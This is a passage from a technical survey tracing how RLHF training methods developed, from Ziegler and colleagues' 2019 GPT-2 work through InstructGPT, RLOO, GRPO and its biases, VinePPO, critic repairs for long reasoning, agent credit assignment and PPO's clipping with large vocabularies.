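In 2019 Ziegler and seven colleagues, including three of the 2017 authors, combined the reward model, the KL penalty and PPO in one system. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The reward model was a copy of that model with a new final layer that produced a single number.

People now judged whole outputs. In the robot experiments, a clip was a small piece of a long episode, and the reward model had to spread its score over individual steps, which gave the agent frequent feedback. GPT-2 got only one score per continuation. Ziegler and colleagues showed people four outputs at a time and asked for the best, because reading the prompt took time and comparing four outputs made better use of that time. The formula extends to four options: the chance that output b wins is e^r_b divided by the sum of the same term for all four. An earlier version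 had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

For the RL, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO2, the version of PPO in OpenAI's Baselines library. They trained on two million outputs with a discount factor of 1 and four passes over each batch, and used "default values for the other parameters". They turned off dropout and set the learning rate for the style tasks to 0.0000141, about 1/21 of the rate in PPO's 2017 robot tests.

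They also used each batch as a single minibatch, so four passes took four gradient steps, compared with 320 in the 2017 robot experiments and 12 on Atari. With so few steps on the same data, there was far less policy change for PPO's clipping to limit.

The KL penalty kept the policy near outputs that the reward model could score reliably, and it kept the text varied. In the style tasks, it was also the only thing that rewarded coherence, because the labelers were judging style. In those tasks, a controller adjusted the strength of the penalty to reach a target divergence of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. It changed the strength by at most 2% at a time, whereas PPO's adaptive penalty in 2017 had doubled or halved. Researchers had introduced a learned reward to avoid writing rules by hand, but they still needed one to make the model finish its sentences. That rule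 gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

The 5,000 labels were enough for both style tasks, and using 20,000 brought no clear improvement. People preferred the trained models to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description. On sentiment, they also preferred the trained model 77% of the time to one trained using a classifier of product reviews, which suggests that the human labels reflected something about positive writing that the classifier missed.

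For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels for each of two datasets. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, and CNN/Daily Mail consists of news articles. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained model.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on summaries | 97% | 80% |
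| Summary written by a person | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post, so its summaries were probably not excellent. It mostly copied whole sentences. The labels were also noisy. When picking the best of four TL;DR summaries, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and a labeler and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. On TL;DR, the model trained on 60,000 labels even lost to one trained on 30,000, winning 40% of comparisons, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to noise. Comparing several random seeds would have required paying people to judge each one.

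### Better labels and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues also used Reddit posts, but focused on the labels. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while two researchers agreed on 73%. People chose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%, and these figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. The team also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously during training.

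Stiennon and colleagues also changed the training. They started the policy from a model that had already learned to write summaries by imitation, as the Atari agents of 2018 had started by imitating an expert's play. They also split the policy and the value function into separate networks. The two had shared a network in 2019, as they often did in game-playing agents. An agent that starts from random weights has little learned behavior to damage, but they found that updates to the value function in a shared network could damage a pretrained policy early in training. They started the new value network from the reward model's weights.

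Their models were built like GPT-3 and had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The published dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. The larger model did better, partly because it wrote longer summaries. With length held equal, people preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 23% of the posters' summaries.

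The models also summarized news articles well, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. On CNN/Daily Mail, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were nearly as good as those from a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, and they were much shorter. This makes it less likely that the method only taught the model patterns specific to Reddit.

Stiennon and colleagues did not test their method against a supervised model trained on high-quality demonstrations that took as much effort to collect. The labelers' comparisons had taken thousands of hours, and the team could not afford to spend as much on demonstrations, so their supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. The results show that human feedback beat imitation of ordinary summaries, but they don't show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from paying careful people to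 think about summaries. The RL stage also took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang and colleagues used the same recipe for InstructGPT but applied it to a wider range of tasks. Most prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, who asked for stories, ideas, answers and rewritten text. Only about 4% of the requests were for summaries.

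About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so this produced far more comparisons than showing two answers at a time. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass. They therefore kept each prompt's pairs together as one training example. The RL stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because larger reward models could be unstable in training and needed more compute.

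Ouyang and colleagues described the RL problem as a bandit, with one reward per answer. But they applied the KL penalty at each token and trained a value function, as one would for a task with many steps.

Ouyang and colleagues also added a safeguard that had no counterpart in games. After PPO training, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, so they mixed each PPO update with one that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. This reversed most of the decline, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before.

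People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. Both figures combine the effects of demonstrations and RL, so the 73.4% win rate against the supervised baseline better indicates what the later stages added. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

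### Settings that came along with the code

Two reproductions show how much the phrase "default values for the other parameters" leaves unstated. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a Hugging Face team rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code and matched its learning curves on the style tasks, but found the summarisation tasks too slow and brittle to reproduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced the 2020 summarisation work using three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with four seeds each. They followed the settings of Stiennon and colleagues closely and changed mainly the learning rate.

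| Setting | PPO in 2017 | PPO for summaries, 2024 reproduction | How it reached text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip range | 0.2 for robots, 0.1 shrinking to 0 for Atari | 0.2 | Inherited |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | Inherited |
| Clipping of the value function | In the code, absent from the paper | On, at 0.2 | Inherited |
| Normalised advantages | Common in PPO code | On | Inherited |
| Passes over each batch | 10 for robots, 3 for Atari | 4 | Kept from the 2019 setup |
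| Minibatches per batch | 32 for robots, 4 for Atari | 1 | Changed for text |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 | Changed for text |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 for robots, 0.00025 for Atari | 0.000003 | Tuned in 2020, then changed |
| Dropout | Supported | Off | Changed for a stated reason |

The clip range, λ and value clipping have the least evidence behind them. Ziegler and colleagues used the defaults without testing alternatives, and Huang and colleagues copied the values from the 2020 work. Earlier tests supported a λ of 0.95, but on simulated robots rather than language models. Andrychowicz and colleagues found in 2020 that value clipping hurt the performance of their simulated robots.

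The inherited clip range may not have mattered much at first. Hugging Face recorded statistics from the first two passes of OpenAI's original code, and the ratio had left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 for about one token in 220. That figure covers only the very start of one run, but it is consistent with a low learning rate and four gradient steps per batch.

Researchers had better grounds for some other choices, such as turning off dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so the same network gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. Huang and colleagues explain that this makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves PPO's ratios away from 1 before the policy has changed. PPO's compatibility with dropout, one of its original advantages over TRPO, therefore went unused.

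Huang and colleagues tested a normalisation step from the 2019 code, which divided the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation, much as the game-era code had rescaled rewards. With this step, the models wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred them less often. At equal lengths, models with and without the step performed about the same, so it seems to have affected length more than quality.

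Hugging Face also found an unintended difference caused by the choice of programming library. OpenAI wrote its 2019 code in TensorFlow, and most researchers later moved to PyTorch. Both include Adam, the standard optimiser that turns gradients into changes in the weights, but they put a small constant in different places in the formula. With the same settings, PyTorch's version took much larger steps early in training. After two passes, the largest ratio was 1.81 instead of 1.23, and the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies was about six times as large. Rewriting Adam in the TensorFlow style brought both numbers roughly back to their original levels. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version, but the largest, GPT-2 XL, moved much further from its starting point with PyTorch's. Henderson and colleagues had seen something similar on the hopper,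 where a larger network made the same PPO settings far less stable.

Results again varied with the random seed. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from Huang and colleagues' largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The four runs of the smallest model differed only in their seeds, but two of them drifted far from the reference model, to divergences of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

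### The recipe from 2017 to 2022

All five projects used comparisons and a learned reward, but the algorithm, the starting policy and most of the safeguards changed. The 2017 system used an ensemble of reward models, while the three text projects each trained against a single reward model and relied on the KL penalty.

| Project | Starting policy | RL algorithm | What people judged | Number of labels | Safeguards |
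|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | Random weights | TRPO | Pairs of 1.5-second clips | 700 per task | Three reward models; new labels during training |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Random weights | A2C | Pairs of 1.7-second clips | 5,500 per game | Three reward models; new labels during training |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Imitation of an expert player | Deep Q-learning from demonstrations | Pairs of 1.7-second clips | Up to 6,800 per game, mostly simulated | Demonstrations; new labels during training |
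| Ziegler and colleagues, style | GPT-2, fine-tuned on books | PPO | Best of four continuations | 5,000 per task | KL penalty; fixed score for unfinished sentences |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | GPT-2 | PPO | Best of four summaries | 60,000 per dataset | KL penalty; new labels during training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style model, fine-tuned on summaries | PPO | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 | KL penalty; separate value network; close checks on labelers |
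| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, fine-tuned on demonstrations | PPO | Rankings of four to nine answers | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | KL penalty; pretraining text mixed into updates |

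## Whether each token is a move: credit, discounting and the critic

PPO computes a separate advantage for every move, which helps in a game like Breakout, where points arrive throughout. OpenAI's language-model code kept this method and treated each token as a move. But a text changes only when the model adds a token, so all the uncertainty comes from the model's own later choices. In RLHF, only the finished answer gets a score, and earlier tokens receive no reward apart from their share of the KL penalty.

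### Game settings on a long answer

The table shows how much of a single final reward PPO's 2017 settings for γ and λ would pass back to an earlier token.

| Distance from the end | Reward left after discounting, γ = 0.99 | Weight of the final surprise, λ = 0.95 and γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 tokens | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 100 tokens | 0.37 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.00004 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |

The discount shrinks the reward itself. With γ at 0.99, a correct answer that earns a reward of 1 would be worth 0.37 at the first token if it ended after 100 tokens, and almost nothing if it ended after 1,000. Training would therefore strongly favour short answers, which gave researchers working on text good reason to set γ to 1.

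The effect of λ depends on the critic, the learned value function. Suppose a model makes a fatal algebra mistake at token 300 of a 1,000-token solution. An accurate critic lowers its prediction at that token, so the surprise falls on the token that caused it and the final reward adds no further surprise. If the critic misses the mistake, the surprise comes only at the end, and its weight at token 300 is practically zero. A λ of 0.95 is therefore safe on long answers only with a good critic. The GPT-2 continuations of 2019 were 24 tokens long, so even the first token received about 31% of the final surprise directly, which may be why the inherited λ caused no obvious trouble.

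### The whole answer as one action

The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When REINFORCE treats the whole answer as a single action, it multiplies the gradient of the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by the score minus a baseline, so every token gets the same multiplier. A token-by-token method with γ = 1 and λ = 1 multiplies each token's term by the score minus the critic's prediction at that token. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the two methods differ only in their baselines. The practical question is whether a prediction at every token is worth the trouble of training a critic.

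In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued against treating each token as a move. They thought the noisy gradients and ruinous updates that PPO guards against rarely arise in a language model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Earlier researchers had seen REINFORCE fail on text, where the number of possible actions is huge, but they had started from random or weak models. The fine-tuned Llama model that Ahmadian and colleagues examined seldom had many likely tokens to choose from. After the first token, the most probable next token usually held about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 out of 32,000 held more than 90%.

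"Back to Basics" tested PPO's parts one at a time. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained for dialogue, reward rose as λ increased from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so the best setting was the one with no bias from the critic. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, since training took only two gradient steps on each batch. Turning clipping off did no harm, and removing the probability ratio as well gave slightly better results, if anything.

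In the main comparison, GPT-4 judged the trained models' summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) against reference summaries. It also judged the models' replies in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) against the replies that people had preferred in the dataset. "Plain policy gradient" in the table means the token-by-token method with λ = 1 and no clipping. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several answers to each prompt and uses them as baselines for one another. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model on preference pairs without a reward model or RL.

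| Method | Baseline | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient | Critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two samples | The other answer | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four samples | The other three answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | None | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

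Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that modelling partial answers is unnecessary in RLHF. Their results support this, but the choice between tokens and whole answers made little difference. Switching from the plain policy gradient to REINFORCE added between 0.3 and 3 percentage points. With Llama, the largest gain, 20 points, came from setting λ to 1 and dropping PPO's ratio and clipping. Since clipping had hardly mattered in the earlier test, the biased advantages are the more likely cause of the gap. RLOO improved results further but required generating two or four answers per prompt.

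### How strong was the PPO baseline?

PPO's replies in the Llama test averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model answered, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The other models added an explanation or advice. GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful reply, so a PPO run that had settled on very short answers may account for much of the gap.

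Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show how much PPO depends on its setup. They trained CodeLlama-34B, a code-writing model, on the APPS programming problems and measured how often at least one of five attempts solved an introductory problem. The figure was 38.6% before RL, and PPO with batches of 64 cut it to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

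In their dialogue test on a Llama 2 model, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply 42% of the time and DPO's 30% of the time, with ties in the rest. Ahmadian and colleagues had found DPO far ahead of PPO on the same dataset. The two studies used different base models and reward models, but such a complete reversal adds to the suspicion that the earlier PPO runs were weak. Batch size does not explain the suspected weakness, because Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 512 and 2,048 answers. Unequal tuning of the learning rate does not explain it either, because they tried two values for PPO and three for RLOO but chose the same one for both.

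On TL;DR summarisation, RLOO's 77.9% win rate is about what Huang and colleagues' PPO reproduction achieved with a Pythia model of the same size, though the judges were different.

Xu and colleagues did not test REINFORCE or RLOO, so their results cannot settle which method is best. Together, the two papers provide good evidence that a method without a critic can do about as well as PPO when the answers are short and a reward model scores each one once, but much weaker evidence that it does better.

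### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Kool and colleagues proposed the RLOO estimator in 2019. For each of k answers to a prompt, the baseline is the average reward of the other k − 1:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} Rⱼ

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so it adds no bias. The baseline also adjusts to the difficulty of the prompt. A running average over all prompts would make nearly every answer to an easy prompt look good and nearly every answer to a hard one look bad.

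Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token. Lian points out that GRPO puts the KL penalty directly in the objective, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward.

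Suppose a model gives four answers to a math problem and a checker marks one right and three wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433.

| Method | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1/3 = −0.33 |
| GRPO | 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 | −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Multiplying the last row by 4/3 gives the first row. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved this for any group size G, with a factor of G/(G − 1). That factor amounts to a small change in the learning rate, so the main difference between RLOO's and GRPO's advantages is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero under either method and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

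### What GRPO's averages do

Liu and colleagues found two biases in GRPO's objective, one of which comes from answer length. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. In the example, a wrong answer of 200 tokens gets a penalty of 0.58/200, or 0.0029, per token, while one of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. Similarly, each token of a short right answer gets a larger reward than each token of a long one. Training therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

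The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which increases the relative weight of questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. If four answers in a group of eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and every advantage is 1 or −1. If only one is right, the standard deviation is 0.33 and that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes these lopsided questions as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones, but that is true only of the rare answer. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8 in the even group. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4, so dividing raises the lopsided group's total from 44% to 66% of the even group's.

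Game-playing code also commonly normalised advantages, but usually over the whole batch, as Liu and colleagues note, which rescales every example by the same factor. Normalising separately for each question changes how much weight each question gets relative to the others.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by each answer's length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with both versions. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, without a loss of accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026)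 also reports that, with GRPO's averaging, another small Qwen model's wrong answers were longer than its right ones.

Many people took the growing answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL and no demonstrations, as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed to this growth, but their own measurements give only limited support. On 500 mathematics problems, R1-Zero's wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its right ones about 5,000, a ratio of 1.65. The base model's ratio before RL was 1.67. If the bias had strongly affected R1-Zero, wrong answers should have lengthened proportionally more than right ones. However, the averages leave out answers that ran into the length limit, which could hide some of the effect.

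Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in all five popular open-source PPO programs they checked, some of which predate GRPO, even though PPO's formula doesn't divide by answer length. They suspect the division came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block's tokens divides by a constant, which does no harm. RL answers vary in length, so the same line of code changes the objective. If the division did come from pretraining code, language-model RL inherited unexamined habits from pretraining as well as from games.

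DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group counts equally. It also replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since these provide no signal. In Lian's tests on Countdown, an arithmetic game, DAPO got its best results with this replacement step turned off.

### Why the critic added so little

GRPO's success is puzzling to anyone who learned reinforcement learning on games, where working out which moves mattered was thought to be essential. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in PPO's critic. They had the model finish each of a set of partial solutions to mathematics problems 256 times. The share of correct endings gave a close estimate of the partial solution's true value, which they compared with the critic's prediction.

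Given five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one little more often than the 20% expected by chance. It often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and its errors grew as the solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memory for early steps, which resemble the training data, while later steps are more varied. Yet the critic explained 70% to 90% of the variation in returns, a good score on the usual check. A critic can probably score well on that check by recognising which problems are easy, without knowing which step to take next. If PPO's token-by-token credit was this poor, little would be lost by giving every token the same credit.

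Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with sampling. Their method, VinePPO, has the model write nine continuations from each reasoning step and uses their average reward as the value at that point. Suppose three of nine continuations started just before a step succeed, and eight of nine started just after it do. The step's advantage is 8/9 − 3/9, or about 0.56, and every token in the step gets that advantage. The continuations are used only to estimate values, not as training data.

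The idea comes from the "vine" version of TRPO, which needed a simulator that could return to a saved position. Few game environments offered this, and Gym, the standard interface for RL experiments, can reset only to the start. Returning to a saved position is easy with text, because the partial answer can be fed back to the model to continue. These deterministic transitions make it look unnecessary to treat each token as a move in RLHF, but they also make it possible to assign credit to each token accurately.

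VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two mathematics datasets with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It differed from PPO only in its value estimates, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had searched widely for good PPO settings, so the comparison with PPO is a fairer test of credit assignment than most. Each iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took with the small model and two thirds with the large one. The method needs more compute as solutions lengthen, since every additional step needs its own continuations.

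### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

Reasoning models write far longer answers than these. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, according to Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment for language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that ordinary PPO broke down on such problems. Soon after training began, the model's answers shrank and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced the failure to two practices from earlier work.

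One source of error was starting the critic from the reward model's weights, as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries. Both models turn text into a number, but the reward model has learned to score only finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Used as a critic, it raises its prediction as the answer nears completion, regardless of the quality of the tokens. If the prediction rises by 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, a token far from the end gets an advantage of 0.01/(1 − 0.95), or 0.2, from this rise alone, while one ten tokens from the end gets only 0.08. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias towards early tokens made the answers shorter. They corrected it by first training the critic on answers from a fixed policy until its predictions settled.

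The same fault could help explain why replies in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs averaged 16.5 tokens. With λ = 1, errors in the critic add noise but no bias, and replies in their λ = 1 version averaged 39.1 tokens.

The other habit was λ = 0.95, which Yuan and colleagues trace to MuJoCo and Atari. Rewards there build up over an episode and vary a lot, so reducing variance is worth some bias. A reasoning problem has one reward, at the end. PPO also uses λ to compute the critic's training targets, and with λ = 0.95 the final reward hardly reaches the targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues therefore set λ to 1 for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy, where lower variance still speeds up learning. With both changes, PPO's score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and removing either one lowered the score.

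*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built on this with seven additions to PPO in all. One of them, described in the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), adjusts λ to the length of the answer. A fixed λ reaches back a fixed number of tokens, so no single value suits both a 100-token answer and a 10,000-token one. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, VAPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO on the 2024 AIME. This result does not show how much the improved credit assignment contributed, because VAPO made all seven changes at once and not all of them concern the critic.

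These results largely agree with Ahmadian and colleagues'. Both groups found that the λ used in games was harmful and got better results by setting it to 1, one for the policy and the other for the critic. They disagree about whether to repair the critic or remove it. Removing it does little harm when a reply is 50 tokens long. When reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, a good critic or a good substitute can improve on uniform credit, though DeepSeek-R1 shows that uniform credit can also work well.

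### Agents and the return of real moves

A language model that uses tools is much more like a game player. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a setup in which the model works on a query over several turns. In each turn, it writes out its thinking, takes an action, such as calling a search tool, and receives an observation. The model did not write the observation and often could not have predicted it. A page may fail to load, or a program may pass four tests and fail the fifth. The state now includes things outside the text, such as the contents of a disk, and the model sees only part of that state.

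Zhang therefore treats each token as an action in single-answer reasoning and each whole turn as an action in agent training. This choice greatly changes the effect of discounting. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. A discount of 0.99 per token would reduce the final reward to almost nothing long before it reached the start, while the same discount per turn would leave about 53% of it at the first turn. Atari-era settings are therefore plausible for an agent if each turn is a move.

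Standard GRPO ignores this structure. It gives the same advantage to every token the model generated in an attempt, as *Self-Credit* explains. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins the task, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty. Zhang argues that uniform credit works tolerably in single-answer reasoning, where few decisions are critical, but becomes much less informative over long tasks. Zhang cites one study in which PPO with only a final reward failed to learn good behaviour over many turns, and another in which agents began repeating themselves. However, uniform credit has not failed everywhere. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) lists research assistants and web-browsing agents among the systems that developers have trained with a single reward per attempt.

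VinePPO's solution is harder to apply here because feeding the text back to the model restores the conversation but does not restore a deleted file or unsend an email. Comparing two actions fairly requires a saved copy of the whole environment. Without one, it may be impossible to tell from the logs even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang constructs two environments that produce identical logs, but swapping one action for another raises the average reward by 0.5 in the first and lowers it by 0.5 in the second.

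Several methods compare attempts that the agent has already made. GiGPO (2025) groups similar states from different attempts at a task. If four attempts at an online purchase all reach the same search page, it can compare what the agent did there each time. But many states occur only once, which leaves nothing to compare. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) therefore weights states by how close they are in meaning instead of sorting them into fixed groups, and reports consistent gains with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *TreeHCA* (2026) instead generates new continuations. It steers the sampling towards successful outcomes, corrects for that steering, and scores each turn by how its continuations ended.

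*VETTA* (2026) returns to PPO with a critic. The critic predicts a value for each turn and a value for each token. The method adds a token-level correction to the turn's advantage and centres that correction within the turn, so that it only redistributes credit among the turn's tokens. To save computation, the critic uses only the early layers of the pretrained model.

Zhang's survey, which runs to July 2026, counts 31 core methods for agents or mixed settings and 21 for single-answer reasoning. It does not rank them, because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets. Most evaluations measure only whether the agent completed the task, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. A higher completion rate cannot show whether a method gave credit to the right turns.

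## Whether PPO's limit on updates suits large vocabularies

Developers of language models inherited PPO's clipping rule along with its critic, and the rule now had to work with very unequal probabilities. At any point in a text, nearly all possible next tokens are improbable, but there are so many of them that the model still picks an improbable one fairly often. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled text from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base model and found that 7.8% of the chosen tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less.

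### What a fixed ratio allows

With the usual clip range of 0.2, training on a batch can raise a token's probability by about a fifth before clipping stops the gradient. In an example from *DAPO* (2025), a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, above the maximum possible probability of 1. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that no single range suits both unlikely and likely tokens. Letting a token rise from 0.08 to about 0.48 would take a clip range of 5, which would leave a token at 0.8 with no effective upper limit.

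Qi and colleagues compare two changes that show the problem in both directions. Suppose that in each case the advantage favours the change.

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | PPO with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Stops the gradient |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Lets it continue |

The second change affects the model's behaviour far more. The model used to pick some other token 1% of the time and now does so 20% of the time, yet PPO would let training lower this token's probability further.

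*Total variation divergence* measures how much probability has moved. For an old policy μ and a new policy π,

TV(μ, π) = ½ Σ |π(a) − μ(a)| = ½ E[ |r − 1| ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The average on the right is over tokens drawn from the old policy, and r is the ratio PPO clips. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the token the model sampled, so it relies on a one-sample estimate of the average.

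In the second example, suppose all the other tokens grow in proportion, from a total of 0.01 to 0.20. The true divergence is 0.19. The one-draw estimate is about 0.1 if the model picked the dominant token and 9.5 if it picked any other. Over many draws these estimates average 0.19, but neither is close to it. An agent with four roughly equally likely moves would usually get much steadier estimates.

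### Three repairs from 2025

The DAPO team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, noticed the problem when their model's answers to the same question became nearly identical early in training. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had collapsed. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which suggested that clipping was keeping unlikely tokens from becoming more likely. The team raised the upper clip range from 0.2 to 0.28, a change they called Clip-Higher. They left the lower one at 0.2 because widening it would let training push the probability of rare tokens towards zero.

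Clip-Higher kept entropy higher but had little effect on accuracy. The team added their changes one at a time to GRPO training of Qwen2.5-32B, with 16 gradient steps per batch. Clip-Higher raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 36 to 38, and all the changes together brought it to 50. The small effect is not surprising, because Clip-Higher raises the ceiling for a token with probability 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128.

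*Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports that a higher upper limit preserves entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains this by showing that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. Li and colleagues cite a finding that when the limits are equal, the upper one has the stronger effect, so entropy falls even when the rewards are random.

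MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had similar trouble with *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its base model gave low probabilities to words such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. After the first gradient step on a batch, the ratios of these words were often so high that clipping excluded them from the later steps. MiniMax took 16 steps per batch and found Clip-Higher less effective in its setup.

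Its own method, CISPO, uses the gradient

min(r, cap) · A · ∇ log π

and treats the first factor as a fixed weight. If "Wait" has doubled in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 in a good answer, PPO stops raising it, while CISPO continues with a weight no larger than the cap. The cap limits how much one token contributes to a step, but not how far the policy can move. In a controlled test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many training steps. MiniMax still used it in 2026 for *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

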